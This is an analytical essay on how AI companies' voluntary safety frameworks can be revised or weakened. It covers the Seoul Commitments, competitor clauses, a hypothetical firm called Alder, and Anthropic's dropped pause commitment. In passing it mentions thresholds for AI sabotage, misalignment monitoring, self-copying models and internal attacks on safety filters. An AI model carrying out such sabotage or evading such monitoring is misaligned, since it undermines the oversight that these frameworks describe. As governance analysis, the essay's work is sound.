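- W may be no more than the cost of running a useless filter. But it could be much larger if the old safeguard takes staff away from a new danger, or if, as Anthropic has argued about pausing, a careful company loses ground to less careful rivals.
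- q depends on how strongly commercial pressure affects the company's decisions, and on whether anyone outside could stop it.
- D could be enormous if AI could cause a catastrophe, though some scholars think that such fears are overblown.

People who expect a catastrophe often conclude that D settles the matter, which can be right if W is small. If D were 1,000 and W still 5, the fixed promise would be better even if the safeguard were certain to go out of date and the company had only a 1% chance of dropping a needed one, because the expected loss would be 10 under the open promise and 5 under the fixed one. But if an obsolete safeguard left the public exposed to a new catastrophic danger, W would be very large too, and the choice would again depend on whether the outdated promise or the company's discretion was more likely to cause the disaster.

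### What happened in other industries

The American food industry provides the most detailed evidence. In 1996, the Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to adopt Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. Each plant had to identify the hazards at every stage of production, find the points where it could control them, set a limit for each point, and decide what to do if it exceeded the limit. It also had to keep records for inspectors, but it could choose its own limits and technology.

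After the change, the department's tests found Salmonella in between 10% and 60% fewer samples, depending on the type of meat. Infections from the seven foodborne bacteria that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tracked fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer, who report these figures, describe them as before-and-after comparisons that don't control for other causes. Meat plants had to meet the department's limits on Salmonella itself, a rule on results, as well as a duty to plan, so the fall cannot be credited to planning alone.

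Many of the plans were also poor. The department examined 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations at 44, while 42 had not fully analysed their hazards. These were less than 1% of the plants it inspected, but the findings suggest either that incomplete planning can do some good or that the limits and inspections produced much of the benefit.

The evidence on chemical safety is weaker. After an accident at Bhopal in India killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, American regulators began to require firms to analyse what could go wrong in their plants, write operating procedures and audit themselves. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, and both industry and unions supported the rules. But the workplace safety rule dates only from 1992, halfway through that period, and the environmental regulator's version from 1996.

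A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals comes closest to a pure process commitment. Firms that used large quantities had to study their use and write a plan to reduce it, and a state-authorised planner had to certify the plan. Firms did not have to carry out the plan, and the public could not see it. Even so, about 80% of the facilities in one survey said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. The state reported that between 1990 and 1999, firms' use of toxic chemicals fell by 41% and their emissions by 87%.

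These are large reductions, but other New England states without comparable laws also cut emissions faster than the national average. The survey relied on facilities' own reports. The law was also designed to find savings that made economic sense for the firms. Its results therefore show that planning can be enough when the firm benefits, but not that a company would adopt a safeguard that only cost it money.

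Coglianese and Nash (2006) noted that research on such programmes lagged behind their use. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, they concluded that these strategies can bring improvements, but that the results were "unlikely to be significant or reliable enough" for society to make them its main form of environmental protection.

### Legal duties, inspectors and auditors

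All three American programmes imposed legal duties, so none shows how well voluntary planning works. The food and chemical rules also required firms to carry out their plans and allow inspections. Massachusetts could do without these requirements only because many of the changes saved money. Under a voluntary European scheme, many firms adopted official guidelines for environmental management, but Coglianese and Lazer warn that some may join such schemes for publicity, since nobody forces them to carry out their plans.

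Inspections also vary greatly in what they reveal. The Food and Drug Administration visited fish processors once a year and looked at a single product line. In about half the visits, that line wasn't running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Three years after the planning rules took effect, most processors' plans still did not comply.

The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but most of them could judge only whether the plant was following its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Its two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. AI regulators could face the same problem. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, but judging practices well may require almost as much expertise as writing the rules.

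Private auditors can supply some of that expertise. But if the firm chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, and the regulator has to watch both. The White House accord of September 2026 carries this risk. It also shares the weakness of the meat inspections, because its auditors assess whether controls work as intended, not whether the company designed them well.

Firms also control much of the information that inspectors see. A plant gains little by listing a hazard that inspectors would never find, especially if it is expensive to fix. The more a programme relies on the firm's private knowledge, the more easily the firm can hide what it knows. Whistleblower protection and independent measurements can help, and both would matter at least as much in AI, where the company usually runs the tests and owns the results.

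### Can procedures take the place of change?

A company can hire a safety team, adopt a policy and publish reports without making its product much safer. Sociologists of law call this symbolic compliance. Managers may do it in good faith, believing that a completed report proves they have dealt with the risk. It can do harm if it also satisfies legislators and the public, because a company with an impressive framework may then face less pressure than one with none.

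In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted more bluntly, in a passage Gallagher quotes, that AI companies' safety frameworks "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They argued that frontier companies depend on investors and suppliers of computing power, who will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. In their view, even a company that began with a sincere concern for safety would have to put profit first to stay at the frontier. Gallagher thinks events at four companies have confirmed the prediction, most importantly Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause.

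One reply is that companies can't easily abandon a public promise. A company that does so looks hypocritical to customers, regulators and its own staff. It may have built teams and routines around the promise that are hard to dismantle, and it may face legal claims if it used the promise to attract customers or investors. Executives also have motives other than profit, and safety often makes for a better product. These pressures may only delay or soften a retreat, and how strong they are is an empirical question.

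Another reply is that the prediction counts against fixed promises at least as much as open ones. Anthropic's commitment to pause was substantive, and the company removed it. If commercial pressure can overcome any voluntary promise, a stricter promise only gives the company more to break, and the fixed promise in the worked example loses its advantage. Hermle and Leicht's argument is therefore best read as a case for law, and it does not settle which kind of promise a company should make in the meantime.

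Symbolic compliance is a greater problem for process commitments, because a company can fulfil them with paperwork. The best defence is a procedure whose result the company does not control, such as a test that an outside laboratory designs and runs. Gallagher suggests borrowing from financial accounting. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, an independent nonprofit overseen by a federal regulator, writes the accounting rules for public companies. An AI equivalent could update safeguards as the technology changed without leaving the decision to the companies that have to pay for them. No such body existed when Gallagher wrote in 2026.

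## How can a company change its safeguards and still keep its promise?

A company that has promised to follow its own safety framework can weaken its safeguards without breaking that promise. It can rewrite the framework, or keep the wording and apply it more leniently. The Seoul Commitments expressly allow rewriting, and the leading companies' frameworks give them enough discretion to easily apply the wording more leniently.

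### What the Seoul revision clause allows

Under the introduction to the Seoul Commitments, in AGORA's copy, companies' "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" to the pledge's three outcomes "may evolve in the future" because the science is still evolving. A company that changes its approach must publish an update explaining the change and its reasons.

The clause covers changes that weaken safeguards as well as those that strengthen them. A company needs no approval and does not have to give notice, so it could publish an update the day it releases a model. The mention of science explains why the clause exists but is not worded as a condition, so a company could give a commercial reason for a change, such as a rival's lead. An update can also be public without attracting much attention. Google DeepMind released version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026 without the press release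 that earlier versions had, according to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

The company must still follow its framework until it changes it. It must also publish the change, even if the change is embarrassing. Paragraph VII lets companies withhold dangerous or commercially sensitive details, but the revision clause has no such exception.

The clause clearly covers a change of method, such as a new test for biological risk. It also covers moving a threshold, since paragraph II lets each company set its own thresholds. A company with several thresholds could probably drop one, because the pledge doesn't list the risks a framework must cover.

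Whether a company could abandon all its thresholds is less clear. On a broad reading, paragraphs I to VIII are the "approaches" that may evolve, so a company could replace its thresholds, and even its promise to halt, with another way of managing risk. On a narrow reading, a company must always do what the paragraphs describe and may change only how it does so. The words in brackets support the broad reading. But that reading would bind companies only to three vague outcomes and a duty to explain themselves, and governments are unlikely to have asked for eight detailed paragraphs that a company could discard by announcement. The narrow reading therefore seems better, though a company could make a reasonable case for the broad one.

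### Rewriting the framework

The most direct way is to amend the framework just before releasing a model that would violate it. If a filter falls short of the promised standard, the company lowers the standard, publishes the amended framework and releases the model.

Companies differ in who must approve changes. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which describes itself as "a living document", an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed proposed changes and made a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decided, and the board could reverse the decision. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the board had to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that also received the company's risk assessments. Anthropic promised to update the public text before any change took effect and to record the differences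 in a change log. This promise went further than the Seoul Commitments, but one day's notice would have satisfied it.

A company can also redefine a threshold so that its new model falls below it. Sometimes a threshold rises without any amendment. Many thresholds depend on how much a model adds to the tools people already have, and if those tools include other AI models, each new model adds less. OpenAI prevented this by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic used the online resources of 2023 as its baseline. Either company could have raised the threshold only by visibly amending its framework, for instance by choosing a later year.

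Google DeepMind also uses "alert thresholds", which warn that a model may soon reach a dangerous level of capability. Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's response to an alert may include updating the threshold if it judges that the danger is still distant and the risk acceptable. This is reasonable if the threshold was too sensitive, but it also allows the company to change a threshold after a model has reached it.

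Replacing a list of controls with a general standard gives a company more freedom to change its safeguards. Suppose a framework requires a filter, identity checks and human review of suspicious accounts. If the company replaces that list with "safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk", it can later drop the identity checks without amending the framework.

OpenAI's framework required specific practices to protect the weights of a "High" model, including multi-factor authentication, independent security audits and staff on call around the clock. For misuse, however, it gave filters, monitoring and identity checks only as examples, and warned readers not to treat them as a definitive checklist. A general standard can still be more demanding than a list. Anthropic required safeguards that were robust to persistent attempts at misuse, so an ineffective filter would have failed even if it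 was the kind a list would require. But Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the standard.

A company can also turn a requirement into a goal by changing a verb, from "will" to "aim to" or from "require" to "recommend". Readers may miss the difference because the subject and the numbers can stay the same. In its 2026 framework, for example, Anthropic turned some of its own requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. Google DeepMind recommends a level of security for each dangerous capability, but may accept a lower level if it judges its security adequate. It could therefore miss the recommended level and still follow its framework.

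### Applying the same words more leniently

A company can leave a threshold unchanged and decide that its model has not crossed it. OpenAI used both test results and "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" to make this decision. Its Safety Advisory Group made the assessment, but OpenAI's leadership appointed the group's members and could decide without the group.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, made the final decision. They had to show that the model was far enough below the threshold, and if they could not, Anthropic had to act as though the model had crossed it. Weak evidence therefore counted against release, which made wishful thinking harder. But the same two people judged whether the evidence was strong enough, and either could decide what an unintentionally ambiguous passage of the policy meant.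 Anthropic also planned a yearly outside review, but only of whether it had followed its procedures, "not substantive outcomes".

The company can also decide that a model or a use falls outside the framework. OpenAI's framework applied to a new or updated deployment only if that deployment had a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that an earlier report on safeguards did not cover. The advisory group settled unclear cases. Google DeepMind may skip its full capability assessment for a low-risk external deployment, such as access for a few trusted testers, if its internal governance body accepts the remaining risk.

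These exceptions save companies from repeating expensive tests for every minor update. They become a problem if a company describes a much stronger model as an update, or wide access as a trial. The definition of harm also affects which risks a framework covers. OpenAI counted harm as severe only if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. If OpenAI raised those figures, its framework would no longer cover some risks, even though every threshold stayed the same.

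A company may also have more than one framework. OpenAI has a separate document for its legal duties, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* warns that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. A critic who accuses OpenAI of breaking a promise therefore has to check which document contains it.

### Competitor clauses before 2026

Under a competitor clause, a company may lower its safeguards because a rival has weaker ones. The usual argument is that if a rival's unprotected model already puts the public in danger, a second one adds little risk. Supporters also worry that careful companies will fall behind careless ones.

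Anthropic's original 2023 clause was very narrow. It applied only in an "extreme emergency", according to a footnote in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. The example was a situation in which a clearly bad actor's recklessness was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. Anthropic broadened the clause considerably in the second version of its policy. The table compares the May 2025 wording with the clauses that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted that year. The Google DeepMind column is based on version 2.0 of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025).

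| | Google DeepMind, February 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Other organisations do not adopt similar protocols | A rival develops or releases a "High" or "Critical" model without comparable safeguards | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and seriously endangers the world |
| Proof required | None stated | The company must "rigorously confirm" the trigger | None stated |
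| What the company may change | Whether it adopts its protocols | Safeguards in the same area of risk | The safeguards it requires |
| Limit on added risk | None stated | No meaningful increase in overall risk | None stated, but the company assumes that it would add little |
| Minimum safeguard | None stated | More protective than the rival's | None stated |
| What the company must do | Nothing stated | Acknowledge the change publicly and share evidence that its safeguards are still stronger | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI and invest in making the case for US regulation |

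Google DeepMind's clause was the loosest. Its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols", so the company could have justified a change just because others lacked similar rules. Anthropic's clause required a serious danger, but Anthropic could have acted on a forecast, because the rival only had to be "on track to imminently pass" a threshold. Anthropic put the clause in a footnote to its rule on policy changes, which suggests that the board would have had to approve any use of it. Williams and Freund conclude that the clause made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle.

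OpenAI's clause was the strictest of the three, but it drew criticism as soon as it appeared. Fortune (2025) reported objections to the sentence OpenAI used to summarise it, "we may adjust our requirements". The sentence sounds worse alone than in context, because OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists the conditions for an adjustment immediately after it.

Even so, OpenAI's conditions might have allowed a large reduction in safeguards. If a rival had no filter, almost any filter would be "more protective". The limit on added risk also becomes easier to meet as the rival's safeguards get worse, because anyone who wants dangerous help can already get it from the rival.

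Suppose five companies have equally capable models and one removes its biological filter. The other four then remove theirs, each calculating, perhaps correctly, that doing so adds little risk. If a regulator later makes the first company restore its filter, the other four models are still unprotected, though the reasoning for removing their filters held only while the first model was unprotected. The argument for lowering safeguards is stronger if a rival has published its model's weights, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

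Comparisons with rivals can also affect ordinary release decisions. When OpenAI's advisory group judged whether safeguards were sufficient, it considered the "baseline risk from other deployments", including rivals' models and their safeguards. OpenAI did not expressly apply the conditions in its competitor clause, such as public acknowledgement, to this judgment. Arguably, the stricter competitor clause should apply whenever a rival's conduct changes the result, but the framework left this unclear.

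Google DeepMind had dropped its "may depend" sentence by September 2025, but under version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the company still considered rivals' weak safeguards when deciding whether its own risk was acceptable. If similarly capable models had few safeguards, the risk added by the company's own release was "likely low". The company could also treat its security as adequate if it matched the security of similar models. A company can therefore delete its clause about competitors and still respond to them through internal decisions, which are harder for outsiders to follow than an amendment.

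### One company, three frameworks

Suppose a company called Alder has signed the Seoul Commitments. Version 1 of its framework has a threshold for models that can help a novice make a known pathogen. Alder promises not to release such a model unless its filter stops at least 95% of a published set of test attacks. Version 1 also has a revision clause that lets Alder change the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

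Alder's next model crosses the threshold, and the filter stops only 80% of the test attacks. Alder holds the model back at first. A month later, it publishes version 2, which requires only "a filter that keeps the risk acceptable". Alder explains the change by saying that the test attacks were unrealistic. It judges that 80% is acceptable and releases the model.

The following year, a rival releases an equally capable model with no filter. Alder switches off its own filter on a Monday. On Friday it publishes version 3, which moves the threshold to models that can help experts design new pathogens, and gives the rival's release as its reason.

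| Step | Seoul Commitments | Framework in force | Version 1's safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder holds the model back | Kept | Kept (version 1) | Kept |
| It publishes version 2 and releases the model with the 80% filter | Kept, if it honestly judges the risk acceptable | Kept (version 2) | Abandoned |
| It switches the filter off on Monday | Broken, because it has not followed its framework | Broken (version 2) | Abandoned |
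| It publishes version 3 on Friday and leaves the filter off | Kept from then on | Kept from then on (version 3) | Abandoned |

Alder broke its promise only from Monday to Friday, although the public has lost all of the filter's protection. Alder could have avoided the breach by publishing version 3 first. Publishing it without giving reasons would have broken both the Seoul Commitments and the revision clause, even though the missing explanation would not have changed the danger.

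Alder can also say, correctly, that it never promised to keep the 95% standard permanently, since version 1 allowed revisions. But the standard gave little assurance to customers and officials who relied on it, because Alder had promised to meet it only until the next version.

### Wording that would close the routes

Better drafting could close each route, though this would have drawbacks. The wording in the table is invented, and the last column gives the closest provisions in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

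| Route | Wording that would close it | Cost | Closest real provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amending before a release | "A weaker rule takes effect 90 days after publication and never applies to a model already in training." | The company cannot quickly drop a safeguard that turns out to do harm | Anthropic published changes before they took effect, with no minimum period |
| Redefining a threshold | "We will not raise a threshold without the approval of [a named outside body]." | An overcautious threshold lasts longer, and the outside body needs expertise | OpenAI and Anthropic fixed the year of comparison, but could amend it |
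| Judging that the model is below the threshold | "We will treat a model as over the threshold unless an independent laboratory finds that it is not." | Delays and false alarms, and a need for qualified laboratories | Anthropic had to treat a model as over the threshold unless it could show otherwise, but judged this itself |
| Replacing controls with a general standard | "We will keep these safeguards, or replace them with others that published tests show to be as effective." | More testing, and published results may help attackers | OpenAI had a list of required security practices |
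| Narrowing the scope | "This framework covers every model trained with more than [a stated amount] of computing power, including models for internal use." | The company has to test some harmless models, and small but dangerous ones may escape | Anthropic required full testing after a fourfold rise in "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms |
| Turning a requirement into a goal | "New goals do not replace any safeguard already in force." | Companies may hesitate to adopt a safeguard that they cannot later drop | Anthropic's 2026 framework keeps its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons |
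| Invoking a competitor clause | "Whatever other developers do, we will not go below [a stated minimum]." | The company may lose customers while the public gains little protection | OpenAI had a minimum, but it depended on the rival's safeguards |

Several of these remedies work only if people can tell when a change weakens the framework, which can be difficult. If a company relaxed its filter but monitored its users more closely, experts could disagree about whether the public was safer. One practical rule would treat a revision as weaker if it allows a release that the previous version would have barred. Under this rule, version 2 of Alder's framework is weaker, whatever Alder thinks of the old test attacks. The rule would also count some harmless changes as weaker, but a notice period would only delay those.

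A company could also hold each model to the version of the framework in force when its training began. This would have stopped Alder from writing version 2 for a model it had already built and tested. The company should have to follow the stricter of the versions in force at the start of training and at release, so that improvements made between the two also apply. The framework would also need to define when training begins, since companies often build new models by training old ones further. The rule would prevent weaker standards only for models already in training, so Alder could still publish version 2 first and then train its next model under it. The update rules in Anthropic's 2025 policy, OpenAI's 2025 framework and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework do not tie models to the version in force when training began.

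Outside approval would last longer, provided the company did not control the outsider. Anthropic had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust about changes to its 2025 policy, but the trust could not veto them. Under the 2026 version, according to Williams and Freund, the trust must approve a risk report if Anthropic decides to proceed partly because doing so would add little risk. A similar power over changes to the framework itself would make the framework harder to weaken. But an outside body that was too cautious or too slow could also block useful revisions.

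A company can use its revision clause to remove any of these protections. If Alder's framework banned weaker safeguards, Alder could publish a version without the ban and then weaken the safeguards. To prevent this, the ban would have to apply to its own removal. An outsider would also need a way to enforce it, such as a contract or a law, because Alder could ignore a rule that only Alder enforced. A notice period is easier to protect this way than a permanent ban, because it delays changes without preventing them. If Alder had to wait 90 days before removing its 90-day notice period, its staff, customers and regulators would have that time to object before the weaker rules applied.

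## What happened to Anthropic's commitment to pause?

Anthropic dropped the commitment on February 24, 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Since 2023 the company had promised not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. It replaced that promise with a narrower one to keep its existing safeguards, along with a list of non-binding goals and a duty to report regularly on its models' risks.

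### The revisions before 2026

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers nine versions:

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Longer testing interval; less prescriptive tests and safeguards; new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
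| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Narrower security standard |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | No pause commitment; new Roadmap, Risk Reports and industry recommendations |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research; statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust may request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
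| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Threshold for automated AI research revised again; fewer staff guaranteed access to unredacted Risk Reports |

Anthropic originally grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It defined ASL-2 and the stricter ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely open, intending to fill them in as it learned more.

Anthropic had promised a full round of tests whenever a model's effective compute rose fourfold or three months of further improvements had accumulated. In October 2024 it extended the three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had led teams to test often at the expense of testing well. Anthropic (2026) also admitted on its policy page that its most recent round had finished three days late.

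Under the same revision, Anthropic no longer had to run tests specified in advance or leave a sixfold margin for further scaling. Instead, it had to make a case that each model was far enough below the thresholds. This could be more demanding, since a model may pass a fixed list of tests and still be dangerous in a way nobody anticipated. But outsiders can check whether a company ran a named test much more easily than whether it made a good case.

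Anthropic also replaced detailed requirements for ASL-3 safeguards with general standards, and withdrew a promise to protect ASL-2 models against distillation, in which someone trains a copy on a model's answers. It changed its threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own into a "checkpoint". A model that reached it would need more testing, but would no longer automatically trigger stricter safeguards.

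In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had built models at the level below. The deadline in this process commitment was useful because it required the company to decide how to recognise the next danger before approaching it. Anthropic said that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

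The revision of May 14, 2025 changed a single footnote. ASL-3 security had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It argued that people seeking help with weapons were more likely to get past a model's filters than to steal its weights, and that few employees could carry out such a theft. Shortly afterwards it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. The amendment mattered in practice only if Anthropic's defences could not already stop the newly excluded insiders, in which case it let the company meet its own standard without adding any protection.

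### What the commitment had said

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risks acceptable. This was a substantive commitment, though Anthropic decided what risk was acceptable and could lower its safeguards under the competitor clause. It also covered training, so the company could not comply only by restricting a dangerous model to internal use.

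By early 2026 the policy was about to become more demanding. On February 10, Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. If a model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a case showing how it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of the policy, which has no threshold at that level. By then Anthropic had already done some of that work in a published report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

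### Plans for Anthropic, recommendations for everyone

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company would do from what it thought the industry should do. The table lists both sets of measures from version 3.4. The classification covers only Anthropic's own plans.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Kind | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
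| Help with known types of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 safeguards | Substantive | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help with novel chemical or biological weapons | Apply safeguards at least as strong to more kinds of use; send policy advice to governments | Substantive, with a process commitment on advice | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with much stronger security |
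| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Describe the models' capabilities, the monitoring and the risk in Risk Reports | Process | Make a strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research in key fields, especially AI | Log and analyse all critical AI development; research new security methods; test alignment; improve internal attacks on its own safeguards; publish reports with outside review | Mixed, and drawn partly from non-binding goals | Make strong arguments that users, thieves, insiders and the models themselves will not cause a catastrophe |

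The plan for known weapons is the firmest promise in the new policy. Anthropic may change the details, but the protection must stay at least as robust, and the filters must be at least as good as the first ones Anthropic built for this purpose. An outsider with access could compare the current filters with the first ones.

The plan for automated research is harder to classify. Anthropic introduces it with "We will" and describes the column as a summary of commitments, but most of the items match goals in its Roadmap, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments. If Anthropic failed to complete the logging system, critics could say it had broken a commitment, and Anthropic could respond that the system was never a hard commitment.

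Anthropic's new policy includes its strongest security standard only among the recommendations. That standard is Security Level 4 on a scale from RAND, an American research institute, and it would protect model weights from theft by state-level attackers. Williams and Freund equate this level with the ASL-4 security standard in the old policy. They also point out that Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its risk categories without giving a reason.

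### The Roadmap and the Risk Reports

The Frontier Safety Roadmap contains goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal, preserved in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), was to become at least as good at getting past its own chemical and biological filters as the combined participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders who find flaws. In February 2026 the company set a target date of January 1, 2027 and expressed "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. In October it reported that it had met the goal early, after comparing an automated system with bug bounties it had run between April and September.

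Anthropic commits only to maintain a Roadmap, report whether it meets the Roadmap's goals, and set new goals when it meets them. These are all process commitments. The company also promises to "strive to avoid" weakening a goal simply because it cannot reach it, but this commits it only to try, and it can still change the Roadmap.

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all released models, and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. It describes the dangers, test results, safeguards and remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. If Anthropic finds between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds, it must publish a separate analysis within 30 days. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also has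 a section on changes to the RSP.

These too are process commitments. Anthropic could conclude that a model posed a high risk, explain why it was going ahead, and do so without breaking its promise. When a report describes a safeguard, Anthropic commits to keep its practices in line with the description "or track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". It may therefore drop the safeguard if it reports the change, although it "should make a strong attempt" to prevent lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk.

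The policy requires outside review of a report only if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and its public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review. The reviewers publish their findings, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to proceed, unless a comparison with rivals is a major part of the case for proceeding.

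### The promises that depend on competitors

Part of the pause commitment remains in Appendix A, which sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. A "highly capable" model here is one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | Promise | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead | Substantive, while the lead lasts |
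| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed the competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed | Substantive, if all competitors qualify |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make "a significant effort" to match it, without necessarily delaying | Process (effort only) |

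Neither promise to delay covers a situation where several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. That is probably both the most likely situation and the one where commercial pressure on Anthropic would be greatest.

The rules now favour going ahead when Anthropic is uncertain. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to treat a model as over the threshold if it could not show otherwise. Appendix A requires it to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information.

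The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* said that under the new rule, Anthropic would not stop work on a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one. Appendix A has no rule in those terms, but the result could be the same, because a comparable rival model would normally mean that Anthropic had no clear lead.

### Anthropic's reasons

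Anthropic's main argument is that pausing is a collective action problem. The total risk from AI depends on every developer, so if one pauses while the rest continue, those with the weakest safeguards set the pace. The company that pauses also can no longer do safety research on the best models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

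In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it supported also gave unclear results, and stronger models are available by the time such trials end. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it could not make a convincing case from such evidence. It also blamed a political climate that favoured growth and competition over safety.

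Finally, some safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND considers its highest level of security "currently not possible", and thinks reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the intended spirit of the policy.

The case for dropping the commitment depends mostly on the argument about collective action. Ambiguous tests are a reason to improve the tests or to err on the side of caution, as Anthropic had done when it applied ASL-3 safeguards without being sure they were necessary. And a model that needs protection no company can provide is exactly the case for which someone might want a commitment to pause. The difficulty of the safeguards justifies dropping the commitment only if pausing while others continue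 would do more harm than good. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused and less careful rivals moved ahead, "has not yet arisen".

### Karnofsky's defence

According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0. He thinks the unilateral commitment was a mistake from the start and wishes the first version had not given such a strong impression of one. He helped develop the idea of these policies in 2023, before he joined Anthropic. He wanted them to push companies to build safeguards, try out practices that governments could later require, and build agreement about the risks. In his view, none of this required a company to pause alone, and the early proposals already suggested exceptions in case reckless rivals pulled ahead.

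Karnofsky thinks a public target works best if it is ambitious but achievable. The filters against biological weapons were such a target, and he credits the old policy with getting them built. Protection against state-backed thieves was too ambitious a target. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to build such protection by then without halting development, possibly for years. A company in that position is tempted to deny that its models are dangerous, so he expects more honest reports from one that does not have to stop development when it admits a danger.

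He does not rule out a unilateral pause, but he doubts anyone can specify in advance when one would help. He expected that, in the political climate of early 2026, a pause would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He also thought regulators should know that companies would not take the most burdensome precautions on their own.

Karnofsky makes a good case against targets that nobody can meet. He is less convincing about the loss of a firm promise, which is valuable mainly because it limits a company's discretion when the pressure to continue is strongest. A company that decides case by case whether a pause would help will do so under the same pressure. He answers that the company should not bind itself to a pause that may do harm, and that such policies are hard to change anyway. He began arguing for the revision in February 2025, and it took a year.

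### Was it a broken promise?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises. But he argued that it had broken promises people had relied on, and had made it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. Williams and Freund also observe that many people took the pause commitment as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

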